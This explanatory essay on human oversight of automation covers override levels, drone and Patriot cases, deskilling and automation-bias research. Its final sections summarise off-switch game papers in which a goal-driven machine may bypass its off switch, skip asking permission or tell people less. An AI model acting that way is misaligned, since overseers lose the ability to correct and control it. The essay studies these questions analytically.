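| 7: override, sometimes informed | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
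| 8: no override | – | – | – | – | 0 |

At level 5, some people recognise the mistake but don't respond before the countdown ends. At level 6, they have longer to respond, but half the time the damage is already done. Level 7 is the same except that the machine reports only 40% of its mistaken actions, which cuts the chance of correction to about one in seven. At level 8, the person may be fully informed and still unable to act. At level 3, where the machine needs approval, the chance of stopping a mistake would be 0.8 on the same assumptions, because anyone who spots it only has to withhold permission.

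Whether level 5 or level 6 is better depends heavily on how many actions can be undone. If every action could be undone, level 6 would score 0.72, compared with 0.56 for the veto at level 5, because people would have more time. The two levels score the same when about 78% of actions are reversible. A later override can therefore be better than a veto for the drone's route and much worse for its missile, even if the operator is equally good at both jobs.

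The model leaves out the harm an action does before somebody reverses it. It also treats all mistakes as equally serious, though a system could correct 56% of them and still miss the only fatal one. The chances of recognising a mistake and of being able to undo it also affect one another, since an operator who spends an extra minute checking is more likely to recognise a mistake but less likely to be able to undo it.

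The model also leaves out how often the machine is wrong. At level 5, 44% of mistakes go uncorrected, and at level 6, 64% do. But if the level 6 machine made half as many mistakes, only 32 would go uncorrected for every 44 at level 5. Finally, the model includes only the mistakes people fix, not the correct actions they stop.

### Approval and veto in drone experiments

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared approval, veto and manual control in an experiment where operators supervised up to four simulated drones. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that operators had the best performance and situation awareness when the software needed their approval, but that a later study by Ruff and others found no difference. They also object that both studies applied a single level of autonomy to everything from flying the drones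 to managing the mission, which makes it hard to tell which part of the job benefited.

In their experiment, Cummings and Mitchell kept the automation of flying and navigation constant and varied only the help with scheduling and weapons. Each participant supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defences, with orders to hit each target within a set period. The four versions corresponded roughly to levels 1, 2, 4 and 6 of the ten-level list. In the first three, operators had to arm and fire the weapons themselves. In the fourth, the software armed and fired them when its rules allowed, for example when an armed drone was at its assigned target at the right time. Up to 30 seconds before each step, a yellow box for arming or a red one for firing appeared on the screen, and the operator could veto the step.

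The results appear in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), which seems to describe the same experiment. The veto version performed best on several measures, but it also led to drones destroying more friendly targets by mistake. Both results make sense given what each version does when the operator doesn't respond. An operator who had to fire manually and was busy elsewhere would miss the target, whereas with the veto the drone would hit the target on time, even when it shouldn't. Cummings and Mitchell also report signs of automation bias, a tendency to accept what a computer proposes without checking it properly.

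The version that gave the most advice did worst. It predicted busy periods and suggested ways to relieve them. Operators had the final say, but this was of limited use because they responded to the advice by trying to perfect the whole schedule instead of dealing with the next few minutes.

The experiment had only twelve participants, who did two half-hour sessions each, so nobody can have tried all four versions. If the researchers split the group evenly, only three people used the veto. In no version did the software propose to fire and wait for permission, so the experiment compares a veto with firing by hand, not with approval. Since the Ruff studies disagree, the evidence that approval beats a veto is weak, at least for overall performance. But an average score may be the wrong measure, because a commander would probably accept some missed targets to avoid hitting a friendly one.

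### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriots destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

In 2004, the UK Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings on the Tornado. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft from its flight path as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The system interrogated the Tornado electronically to check whether it was friendly, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and they fired in self-defence.

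A human therefore made a decision before the launch, but it didn't prevent the mistake. The board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. In terms of the four chances, the crew knew what the system proposed and could still have prevented it, but they had little chance of recognising that it was wrong, partly because much of what they knew about the track came from the system that had misclassified it.

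The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. This is easier to see in hindsight, and if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the crew. When a system needs approval to act, the operator's silence is safe only if doing nothing is safe, and a crew that believes it is under attack cannot assume that.

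In 2005, a Defense Science Board task force described Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were only nine engagements with ballistic missiles, compared with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very rare error could lead to one being shot down. The task force recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training to make this possible. Adding an approval button would not have been enough, because the crew that hit the Tornado already controlled the decision to fire.

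### When people should not be able to override

People also stop machines that are doing the right thing. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling system started automatically, but the operators cut its flow because they thought the reactor had too much water. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if they had left the system on.

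Even a low rate of mistaken overrides can matter when a machine is usually right. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a machine takes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are wrong, and that its operators stop 56% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. They prevent 28 mistakes but also block about 48 correct actions. The veto is worth having only if a wrong action does at least 1.7 times as much harm as blocking a correct one. That is probably true for a missile, but for an emergency cooling system, blocking a correct action may do more harm than allowing a wrong one.

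Some hazards also develop too fast for people to respond, or leave them unable to. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the pilot no longer has time to avoid the ground with a normal manoeuvre, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. In 2016, a student training with the Arizona Air National Guard blacked out in a hard turn, and the aircraft dived. The system pulled it out of the dive while his instructor was shouting over the radio for him to recover.

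The system acts without asking for approval, which an unconscious pilot could not have given. It waits until the last moment, partly to avoid interfering with pilots who are flying low on purpose. If the pilot does nothing, it pulls the aircraft up, which is the safer outcome in a dive. The override is still worth keeping because a pilot who is awake can use it.

Flight-envelope protection in Airbus airliners gives the pilot less authority. In normal operation, the computers won't let the pilot bank beyond 67 degrees or pull more than 2.5 g, and they keep the wing below the angle to the airflow at which it would stall. In the Boeing 777, the controls get heavier near the limit, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed it. After an Airbus A320 lost both engines over New York in 2009 and came down in the Hudson River, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the protection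 had let the captain pull the stick fully back without risking a stall, which left him one less thing to monitor in the last seconds before impact.

A firm limit can cause harm when the computer enforcing it has false data. In 2008, one of the air data units on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, began sending false readings of the wing's angle to the oncoming air. The flight computers reacted as though the aircraft were close to a stall and pushed the nose down. The captain pulled back on the stick, but at first the aircraft didn't respond. Australian investigators reported that at least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. Airbus had designed the computers to reject bad readings by comparing several sources, but a flaw in the method let some through. As with the Boeing 737 MAX, the people on board recognized that the aircraft was doing the wrong thing before its computers detected the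 error.

A shortage of time favours autonomy on the NASA questionnaire, but Proud and colleagues also point out that ground controllers may not have time during ascent to solve an unforeseen problem. The designers must therefore anticipate the possible situations more completely than for orbit, which is harder and counts against autonomy. If they remove the override because people are too slow, nobody can step in when something happens that the designers did not anticipate.

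Cars raise a milder version of this problem, because the machine can delay giving up control but not refuse to. In J3016, the standard that defines SAE's levels of driving automation, a system at levels 1 to 3 disengages immediately when the driver asks it to. At levels 4 and 5, where the car has to handle its own failures, it is permitted but not required to "delay user-requested disengagement".

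The take-over experiments suggest that a delay in returning control could be useful, because someone who has just woken up or is still holding a phone may ask for control before being ready to drive. A person could also knock the controls by accident. But a passenger who asks for control because a child has run into the road can't wait. A designer can delay the return of the steering until the person is ready, while letting anyone on board make the car brake at once.

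## Do people become worse at stepping in as automation rises?

A driver who has just woken up may need only a few seconds to be ready to steer, but someone who has supervised a machine for years may no longer know how to do its job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating most of a job can make the rest harder for the person who still has to do it. The paper mainly discusses industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

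She argues that designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can, leaving operators the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Usually that means watching the automatic system and taking over when something goes wrong. Operators used to prepare for such emergencies by running the plant by hand every day, but automation has ended that daily practice.

An experienced operator raises the output of a process to a new level smoothly, with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, overcorrects and sends the output swinging around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may now control the plant like a beginner. Such an operator has to wait to see what each adjustment does, and can't easily tell whether a bad result comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction. The operator also has to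 step in when the plant is already behaving strangely and needs better control than usual.

Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly takes over from a computer has no time to do this and has to act on very little information.

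Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a source of information for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can detect trouble instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

A good controller can also hide a fault until it is severe. If a tank springs a small leak, the controller lets in more liquid to keep the level constant. As the leak grows, the controller opens the inlet further, and the operator sees the level fall only after the inlet is fully open. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual control movements as well as unusual results.

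### The most reliable machines

Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. Endsley calls a similar problem the "automation conundrum": as engineers add automation and make it more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to know what is happening or be able to take over.

By her figures, Waymo's self-driving test cars in California travelled an average of 5,596 miles in 2017 between disengagements, the occasions when the automation stopped driving or the driver took over. Mercedes-Benz's cars averaged 4.5 miles. At an average speed of 30 miles an hour, a Mercedes driver would have had to act about every nine minutes, and a Waymo driver about once every 187 hours, or 23 eight-hour shifts. The Waymo cars were much better at driving, but this gave their drivers much less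 reason to stay alert.

A reliable machine can still be safer overall. If the Mercedes driver caught 99% of failures and the Waymo driver only half, the Waymo car would have far fewer uncorrected failures per mile, because it fails over a thousand times less often. The conundrum is about the person's ability to help, which a designer who relies on it may overestimate.

Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce unforeseen faults, so she wanted training to teach general strategies. She found it odd to train people to follow written procedures and then rely on their intelligence when the procedures didn't cover a problem. Where stopping a process is simple and cheap, the automation can shut it down. She thought nobody should build a plant if a failure could happen too fast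 for people to respond, no reliable automatic response existed, and the consequences would be unacceptable.

In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) take Bainbridge's idea that a solution can make its problem worse and apply it to their own field's usual remedies of training, procedures, design and automation.

### Attention, skill and reliance

An operator can fail to step in for three separate reasons. Suppose a computer has been running a pump that is starting to overheat.

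| Problem | The overheating pump | How long it takes to develop | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low situation awareness | The operator hasn't noticed, or doesn't know what the pump has been doing | Minutes | A clearer display, or a more active part in the work |
| Loss of skill | The operator notices, but can't run the pump by hand | Months or years | Regular practice |
| Undue reliance on the machine | The operator could check the temperature and take over, but accepts the computer's verdict that all is well | As the computer builds up a good record | Experience of the computer's mistakes |

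A clearer temperature display would help an operator who had lost track of the pump's state, but it would do little for one who had forgotten how to control the pump.

Loss of skill is the hardest of these to study in a laboratory, because it takes so long. Lee and Seppelt report that some pilots switch off the autopilot to stay in practice. Organisations don't always know which skills to maintain. According to Lee and Seppelt, 75% of the questions on the US Coast Guard's exam for radar operators tested skills that the new equipment had automated. The exam gave too little weight to interpreting traffic and applying navigation rules, which had become more important because the equipment let operators monitor more ships.

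Recent research on AI provides more direct evidence. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen during bowel examinations. The study compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

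Doctors who had come to depend on the markings would show this pattern, but the study wasn't a randomised trial. The patients examined without AI in the later period might have been different, or the doctors might have been busier. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, which makes these explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 software developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a later quiz, while those without one scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill they would need to supervise an AI programmer. The trial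 covered a single short task, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up with more practice.

### Why people rely too much on machines

Researchers divide the mistakes people make when they rely too much on automation into errors of omission and errors of commission. A person makes an error of omission by missing a problem because the machine gave no alert, and an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation from the machine. The *Royal Majesty*'s crew made an error of omission when they kept to the charted course and missed the lights on the shore.

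Much of this reliance is understandable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine takes 500 actions in a shift and gets one in 1,000 wrong, and that each action takes 30 seconds to check. Checking everything would take over four hours a shift and find one mistake every two shifts on average. An operator with other work to do would probably stop checking, and the unchecked actions would almost always be correct.

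People would do better to focus their checks where the machine is weakest, but they often don't know where that is. Lee and Seppelt report that trust changes slowly, so it can stay low after a machine has improved. Trust also sometimes depends on irrelevant features, such as the screen's colours and layout.

Bainbridge argued that if a computer can use more data and work faster than the person checking it, that person can't follow each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. When the person and the computer disagree, it isn't clear which to believe, especially if engineers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. She concluded that if operators had to check the computer in detail, it should decide by methods and at a speed they could follow, even if that made it less efficient.

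### Experiments in which the automation fails

Laboratory experiments mostly test situation awareness. Participants do a task with automation, the automation stops, and researchers measure how well the participants carry on by hand.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that gives advice based on rules. After the system failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the task was automated. The researchers thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People remember a route better if they had to choose it than if they watched a program choose it.

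This and similar experiments led researchers to recommend intermediate levels of automation, to keep people involved while still helping them. Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) tested several levels on a simulated robot for handling nuclear materials. As automation rose, routine performance improved slightly and people reported a lower workload, but they knew less about what was going on and did worse when they had to take over.

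One of Endsley's own studies is an exception. In Endsley and Kaber (1999), *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, participants did a control task in which conditions kept changing. Their situation awareness tended to be better at higher levels of automation, and their performance after a failure hardly depended on the level. They also reported a higher workload with more automation, the opposite of the result with the robot.

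### What 18 experiments add up to

Onnasch and colleagues combined these three experiments with 15 others in their 2014 meta-analysis. They expected more automation to improve routine work but make failures worse, and called this the "lumberjack effect" because the taller a tree is, the farther it falls.

They measured the pattern with Kendall's tau, which is +1 if every step up in automation comes with a better result, –1 if every step comes with a worse one, and 0 if there is no tendency either way. They treated two levels as tied unless the original study had found a statistically significant difference between them. For example, tau would be 0.82 if the highest of three levels was significantly better than the other two and those two were tied.

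| Experiment | Routine performance | Performance after a failure | Reported workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley and Kiris, navigation | – | –0.84 | 0 | –0.84 |
| Kaber, Onal and Endsley, robot | +0.32 | –0.41 | –0.78 | –0.63 |
| Endsley and Kaber, changing conditions | +0.64 | +0.03 | +0.80 | +0.60 |
| Average of all studies with data | +0.51 | –0.34 | –0.24 | –0.29 |

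A minus sign for workload means that people reported less of it as automation rose.

The averages fit the lumberjack pattern, but only nine studies measured performance after a failure, compared with sixteen that measured routine performance. Five of the nine found that performance after a failure got worse with more automation.

Onnasch and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the expected direction. The p-values were 0.03 for performance after a failure and 0.049 for situation awareness. Two-tailed tests, which allow for an effect in either direction, would roughly double these to 0.06 and 0.10, so neither result would be significant at the usual 0.05 level. The p-value for routine performance would still be well below 0.05.

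The method also ignores the size of each effect. An experiment with only two levels can score only +1, 0 or –1, whether operators took one second longer to recover or one minute longer. So the averages show the usual direction of the effect, but a designer can't use them to estimate how much worse a crew would perform.

### From analysing information to choosing actions

The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues is best known for finding that the trade-off was much sharper when automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing or taking an action. In six studies that covered this change, tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to –0.90 for performance after a failure.

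One explanation is that people become worse at stepping in when they no longer do the mental work of choosing. A doctor who receives a computer's diagnosis still has to think about the patient to select a treatment. If the computer selects the treatment too, the doctor can agree without thinking much about the case, and will be less prepared to take over if the computer stops working.

However, the published results give figures for performance after a failure for only two of those six studies. The figures are –0.82 and –1, which average –0.91, close to the reported –0.90. Both studies came from the same small group of researchers, including two of the meta-analysis's four authors. The explanation is plausible, but two related studies are weak support for what has become a general rule about where to stop automating.

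The rule also doesn't imply that people do best at some middle level. Onnasch and colleagues found no level below which automation brought benefits without drawbacks. They recommended that people stay at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions where taking over by hand is a serious concern.

### The nuclear control-room studies

Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that few of these experiments involved professionals. Four studies had participants other than students, and only one of them, with air traffic controllers, measured what happened after a failure. It found no effect of the degree of automation. The meta-analysis therefore provides almost no evidence about how professionals recover from failures.

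Jamieson and Skraaning think more detailed student experiments can't fill this gap, because complex plants differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody could predict from their parts. They prefer to build design principles from realistic studies. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) lists a series of such studies going back to 1997, mostly in a nuclear control-room simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway.

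*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) tested the lumberjack effect directly and did not find the expected trade-off among nuclear operators. The improvement in situation awareness mentioned earlier, from the same researchers' early results, was a large effect across four levels of automation.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulation, measures and results were too limited to support such a strong conclusion. In the title, they concede that the degree of automation (DOA) had no effect in the experiment, but deny that this refutes the theory.

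A small sample could hide a modest effect, but it can't easily explain why situation awareness moved so far in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. The early results don't include a figure for performance when operators had to take over by hand, though. An operator could understand the plant better under automation and still be slow to run it manually.

The two sides are also considering different kinds of failure. In many laboratory studies, the automation stops and the participant has to do the same task manually. In a real plant, one automatic system may malfunction while others keep working, and operators may have a choice of responses. By 2024 the dispute had shifted to what should count as an automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson used airline accidents to show how complicated such failures can be.

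Both sets of results may be right. The students had learned their tasks within hours, so they had little knowledge to fall back on when the computer stopped. Licensed nuclear operators know their plant well and train regularly in simulators, as Bainbridge recommended. If practice protects people from the trade-off, it should appear among the students but not among these operators. A company that automates a job and then cuts training would lose that protection.

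### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator in the driver's seat could see the road and could brake or steer at any time.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and kept changing its prediction of her path. It did not calculate that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay to avoid unnecessary emergency manoeuvres, so the car began to slow and sounded a warning with 0.2 seconds left.

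The operator had been looking down for most of those 5.6 seconds. She looked up about a second before the impact, too late to prevent it. The board concluded that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and that if she had been watching the road, she would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed.

The operator's case is one of low situation awareness, probably made worse by reliance on a car that usually drove itself safely. She plainly still knew how to brake, and the danger was visible on the road ahead, so she was not missing any information she needed from the car. A better display could not have helped while she was looking at something else.

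The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber. The company had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one a few months earlier. It had video of its operators at work but rarely checked it, and it had no adequate way to deal with complacency. An operator who uses a phone at the wheel is responsible for that, but Uber had also given one person a monotonous job that research had long shown people do badly.

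Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the research on partly automated cars as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on, but others did not. Some found an unsuitable mental workload, while others found one similar to manual driving.

### The step into the computer-primary band

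Onnasch and colleagues identified a boundary between analysing and choosing. A computer that recommends a landing site and waits for approval has already crossed it, though it is only at act level 3. If their explanation is correct, some of the harm to the crew's readiness occurs well within the shared band. This evidence does not directly settle whether people become much worse at intervening when a system goes from act level 5 to act level 6.

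In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance*, Hancock (2014) had 12 professional pilots track, monitor and attack targets in a flight simulation. With partial automation, the computer located and identified the target but left the weapon release to the pilot. With full automation, the computer also released the weapon, without any input from the pilot.

The pilots always did the monitoring task by hand, and they responded faster on it when they still had to release the weapon than under full automation, even though full automation left them less to do. Having a small part in the action may have kept them alert. This is evidence that taking people out of an action can affect their other work, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong target or recovered from a failure. The experiment also had no level between human release of the weapon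 and full automation, so it can't separate the effect of losing approval from the effect of losing a veto.

Those two losses could affect attention differently, because a crew has to give an action at least some thought to approve it, but can ignore the chance to veto it. The largest drop in attention might therefore come between act levels 3 and 4, inside the shared band. Level 6 removes the last reason to look before the computer acts, but a crew that has stopped using its veto may not have been looking anyway. To test this, researchers would have to give the same professionals the same task under approval, veto and later override, and have the computer make a rare mistake after a long run of correct actions.

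The line between the bands may matter even less for skill. A flight controller who has approved a thousand computer-planned engine burns has practised approving burns, not planning them, and may be no better at planning one than a controller who only read the reports afterwards.

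## What is an override worth to someone who lacks information?

The power to stop an engine burn is of little use to a flight controller who can't tell a good burn from a bad one. NASA's designers had the same worry when they asked whether a person who overrode the computer would have a better answer.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) include knowledge of the situation in their definition of effective oversight. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argue that an effective overseer must meet four conditions. The first is causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see what to do and when. The third is self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out, and the fourth is fitting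 intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risk.

Causal power corresponds roughly to override. A mere observer and someone whose stop button is broken both lack it. Epistemic access corresponds to information access, but also includes knowing what the button does and what will happen after pressing it. The other two conditions, self-control and the right intentions, concern the person more than the machine. Someone whose mind wanders during a dull shift watching self-driving vehicles lacks self-control, and a racist who deliberately marks down applicants in a university admissions system has the wrong intentions.

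A person needs all four, so no amount of power makes up for a complete lack of knowledge. Sterz and colleagues say that effectiveness comes in degrees, and they deliberately don't specify how much knowledge is enough, since that depends on the context. For a simple decision, one can calculate how much is enough.

### A worked example

Suppose a machine proposes an action that gains 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 10 with probability 0.4. Blocking the action gives 0. If nobody blocks it, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

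An overseer who can always tell good actions from bad will allow the good ones and block the bad ones. This raises the average to 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the override adds 4.

An overseer with no information has the same button but must apply the same rule to every case. Allowing everything gives 2, blocking everything gives 0, and tossing a coin gives 1. The overseer does best by never pressing the button, so the override adds nothing.

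Most overseers know something. Suppose one of them has a signal, such as a warning light, that is right with probability q in good and bad cases alike. Following it gives an average of:

0.6 × q × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 10 = 10q − 4

Following the signal gives more than 2 only if q, the probability that the signal is right, is greater than 0.6. A signal that is right 80% of the time gives 4, so the override adds 2, half of what it adds with perfect information. A signal that is right 55% of the time gives 1.5, so an overseer who follows it does worse than one who ignores it.

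The threshold is 0.6 because the machine's proposals are good 60% of the time. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the overseer's signal has to be right more often than the machine, so an overseer who is right 90% of the time should not override a machine that is right 95% of the time. The threshold falls when a bad action loses more than a good one gains. If the second machine gained 10 when right and lost 100 when wrong, the signal would be worth following once it was right about 66% of the time.

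The override may also be unreliable, perhaps because the action is often over before the person can reach it. If it works with probability r, and the overseer has a signal that is at least 60% accurate, the average gain over having no oversight is:

r × (10q − 6)

| | Signal right 60% of the time | Signal right 80% of the time | Signal always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override never works | 0 | 0 | 0 |
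| Override works half the time | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Override always works | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Losing some information cuts the gain from 4 to 2, as does losing half the override, and the two losses together cut it to 1. The losses multiply, which limits what a designer can achieve by repairing only one of them. Improving the signal from 80% to 100% adds 2 for someone whose override always works, 1 for someone whose override works half the time, and nothing for someone with no override.

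An overseer who is 60% accurate catches 60% of the mistakes but also blocks 40% of the good actions, so the gain from the override is zero.

An override can help an uninformed person only if the machine's actions do more harm than good on average. If they were bad 60% of the time, blocking them all would raise the average outcome from −2 to 0, but someone who expects to block everything has no reason to switch the machine on.

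### The off-switch game

The example assumes that the machine lets people block it. A machine with a fixed goal may have a reason to prevent this, since it can't reach the goal if somebody switches it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this problem to find out when a machine would do better by leaving its off switch enabled.

In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximise the human's payoff but is uncertain about U, which the human knows.

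With the figures from the worked example, acting at once gives an average payoff of 2. Waiting gives 6, because a rational human who knows U blocks the action only when it is harmful. The robot therefore gains 4 by waiting, which is also what the override is worth to a fully informed overseer, because the robot and the human share one payoff.

For any beliefs about U, waiting has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)], which is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by waiting for a rational human, and that it strictly gains if the action could be either good or bad. The proof parallels a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers a rational decision-maker's expected utility. Here the information is the human's choice, which reveals whether U is positive.

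Waiting loses its value if the human's choice is unrelated to U. If the human pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would give only 1.

Real people fall somewhere in between. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human who makes most of their mistakes when little is at stake, and who allows an action worth U with probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

A higher β means a more erratic human. In the worked example, a human with β = 10 makes the right choice 73% of the time, and waiting is worth about 3.3, so the robot should still wait. At β = 25 the human is right just under 60% of the time, and the robot does slightly better by acting at once. The robot stops benefiting from waiting at the same accuracy at which the override becomes worthless to the human.

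If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is:

σ² × (the human's average responsiveness) − |μ| × P(correction)

Responsiveness is how quickly the chance of permission rises with U, and a correction is the human overruling the robot's best guess. A responsive human is more useful to a robot that is more uncertain, but a robot with a strong estimate loses more when it is overruled for no good reason. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

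Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, consider the bell curve and this pattern of human error typically unrealistic. They work out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of error, and find that the choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that a robot certain of the human's preferences never does best by deferring to a human who makes mistakes.

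A designer can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because the robot then can't work out which actions are worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

### When the machine has information the human lacks

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows, but at the top of the NASA scale the computer has data that nobody else can see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives each party its own partial view of the situation while keeping the shared payoff.

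In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. An AI assistant obtains code that works on just one version, and only the assistant can tell which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoff from running the code, and not running it gives 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
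|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person has to decide from the version number alone. They block the code on version 1.0, where it loses 1 on average, and allow it on version 2.0, where it gains 2 on average. The overall average is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. When the assistant does wait, the person can infer that the code is modern, and blocks it on version 1.0. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So even an assistant that shares the person's goals, working with a perfectly rational person, does best by skipping the override half the time.

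Showing the person the type of code would be better still. They would allow only the two combinations that work, for an average of 2, and the assistant could wait every time. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one party knows everything the other knows, that party can make every decision without lowering the payoff. In this example, the assistant could tell the person the type of code in one word.

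A second example shows that a machine should not always defer more often to a human who knows more. The computer now runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or B, with all six combinations equally likely.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

When the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by always waiting. The person allows the code on version 2.0 and blocks it otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. When the person can see the whole number, the assistant does best by running type A at once and waiting only for type B. The person then blocks only the combination that loses 5, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. The assistant defers half as often even though the person knows more. This is because the full version number is most useful to someone who also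 knows that the code is type B, and the assistant conveys that by waiting only for type B.

The example is a poor argument for withholding information from people, since the payoff went up. Garber and colleagues prove that extra information never lowers the best payoff the two parties can achieve together. The example mainly shows that how often a machine asks permission is an unreliable measure of how well oversight works. Garber and colleagues still see a reason to care about deference, because the payoffs in a model may omit some of what people want. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

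All this depends on the person drawing the right conclusion from the machine's request. Garber and colleagues find that if the person judges the action without considering why the machine asked, giving them more information can lower the payoff, so the machine may do better by telling them less.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse operator overseeing a robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. The grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to give way. The robot's sensors have detected a failing bracket, but the operator can't read them and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. For her, the expected value of the grab is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would allow it.

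She can stop the robot only if it asks for review, and a review counts as a loss of 100. Asking wouldn't change the outcome, because she would intervene only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 34%, and she thinks it is lower. So the robot doesn't ask, and the stack probably falls. If she understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would learn of the hazard from the request and stop the grab. The loss would then be 100 instead of 840. She couldn't learn this from a routine approval prompt, because it appears for both safe and dangerous actions.

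### Wrong beliefs, other goals and repeated decisions

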